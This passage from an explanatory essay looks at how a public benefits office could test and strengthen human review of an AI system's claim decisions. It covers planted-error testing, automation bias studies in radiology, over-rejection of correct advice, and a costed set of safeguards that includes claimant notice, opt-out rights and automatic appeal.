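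The office can now estimate how many people are affected by errors its reviewers miss. If the AI makes 1,000 similar errors a year, the reviewers would miss about 600 of them (probably between 460 and 720). The office can also check which kinds of errors they missed. If they caught 15 of 20 wrong dates but only 5 of 30 misread letters, a second opinion on the letters would help more than reminding the reviewers again to be careful. The office could not learn any of this from knowing only that a human is in the loop.

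Professionals have done badly when tested with deliberate errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false alarms from an AI system misled inexperienced readers but not the most experienced. It may therefore be a mistake to assign review to the newest staff on the assumption that the AI has done the hard part.

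A high detection rate isn't enough, because a reviewer could catch all 50 errors by rejecting all 1,000 files. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act on the difference. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants using an AI that was right 75% of the time overrode 39% of its wrong advice but also 28% of its right advice. Since right advice was more common, they rejected about two good answers for every bad one. Showing them explanations and more detailed advice raised the share of appropriate responses from 62% to 67%, but only because they agreed with the AI more often. So the office should also count how many of the other 950 files its reviewers wrongly changed.

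The test could also overstate how well reviewers usually catch errors. If 2% of the office's ordinary files contain errors, the planted ones raise the share to about 7%, and reviewers who see errors more often may check more carefully. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises a similar concern about radiologists, whose threshold for flagging an image may shift when their reading list contains more cancers than usual. Spreading the 50 errors over 10,000 files would reduce this problem. Real past mistakes make the best planted errors, but they can be hard to collect if nobody has noticed them.

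### A full safeguard for the office

The office could combine these measures with rights for claimants. Suppose it receives 10,500 claims a year and 500 claimants ask for a person to decide. The AI recommends refusing 2,000 of the other 10,000. If staff time costs £30 an hour, the safeguards might cost the following:

| Measure | Assumption | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice before the decision | 10,500 letters at 50p | £5,250 |
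| Refusal without penalty | 500 claims decided by hand, 45 minutes each | £11,250 |
| Reviewers with time and authority | 2,000 proposed refusals, 15 minutes each | £15,000 |
| Measured detection | 50 planted errors, 90 minutes each | £2,250 |
| Automatic appeal | 1,920 refusals, 30 minutes each | £28,800 |
| Total | | £62,550 |

Deciding every claim by hand at 45 minutes each would cost £236,250. These figures are invented and leave out the price of the software, but they suggest that an office could pay for serious safeguards and still save money.

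The notice should arrive while the claimant can still choose between the AI and the staff, and it should give the measured error rates of both. If the AI is more accurate, she should know that before she turns it down. Nobody knows how many claimants would read the notice or understand the rates.

For claimants to be able to refuse the AI without penalty, an official's decision must come as quickly as the AI's would, and the office must not record the request as a reason for suspicion. Speed is the harder requirement, because the AI decides in seconds. The office could hold back all its decisions until the slower ones were ready, but then everyone would wait, including people with no money for food. A better solution is to make an advance payment to anyone who chooses a person. That would cost more, and nobody knows how many claimants would then choose a person. If 5,000 did instead of 500,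 the cost of deciding by hand would rise to £112,500.

A reviewer's authority means little if overruling the software counts against her. The office should judge her by whether her decisions are right, not by how often she agrees with the AI, and she should record her own view of each proposed refusal before she sees the AI's reasons. Telling her that she is responsible may not be enough. *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes research on self-driving cars in which drivers generally accepted responsibility, but those who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of the situation. Fifteen minutes per case is a guess. To find out how much time a reviewer needs, the office would have to vary the time and measure how often reviewers catch the AI's mistakes.

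Under automatic appeal, a second official reconsiders every refusal without the claimant having to ask. If 200 of the 2,000 proposed refusals are wrong and the first reviewers catch 40%, 120 wrong refusals remain. If the second officials catch 70% of those, they correct 84, at about £340 per correction. If claimants had to ask and only 12% did, the officials would correct about 10.

The second official should not see the AI's recommendation or her colleague's decision, and she should phone the claimant, who may know something that isn't in the file. She will sometimes overturn correct refusals, which costs public money, so the office should plant both correct and wrong refusals among her cases. The 70% figure is an assumption, and the first reviewer may take less care if she knows that someone else will check every refusal. Only a trial of the measures together could show how much that would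 reduce the benefit.
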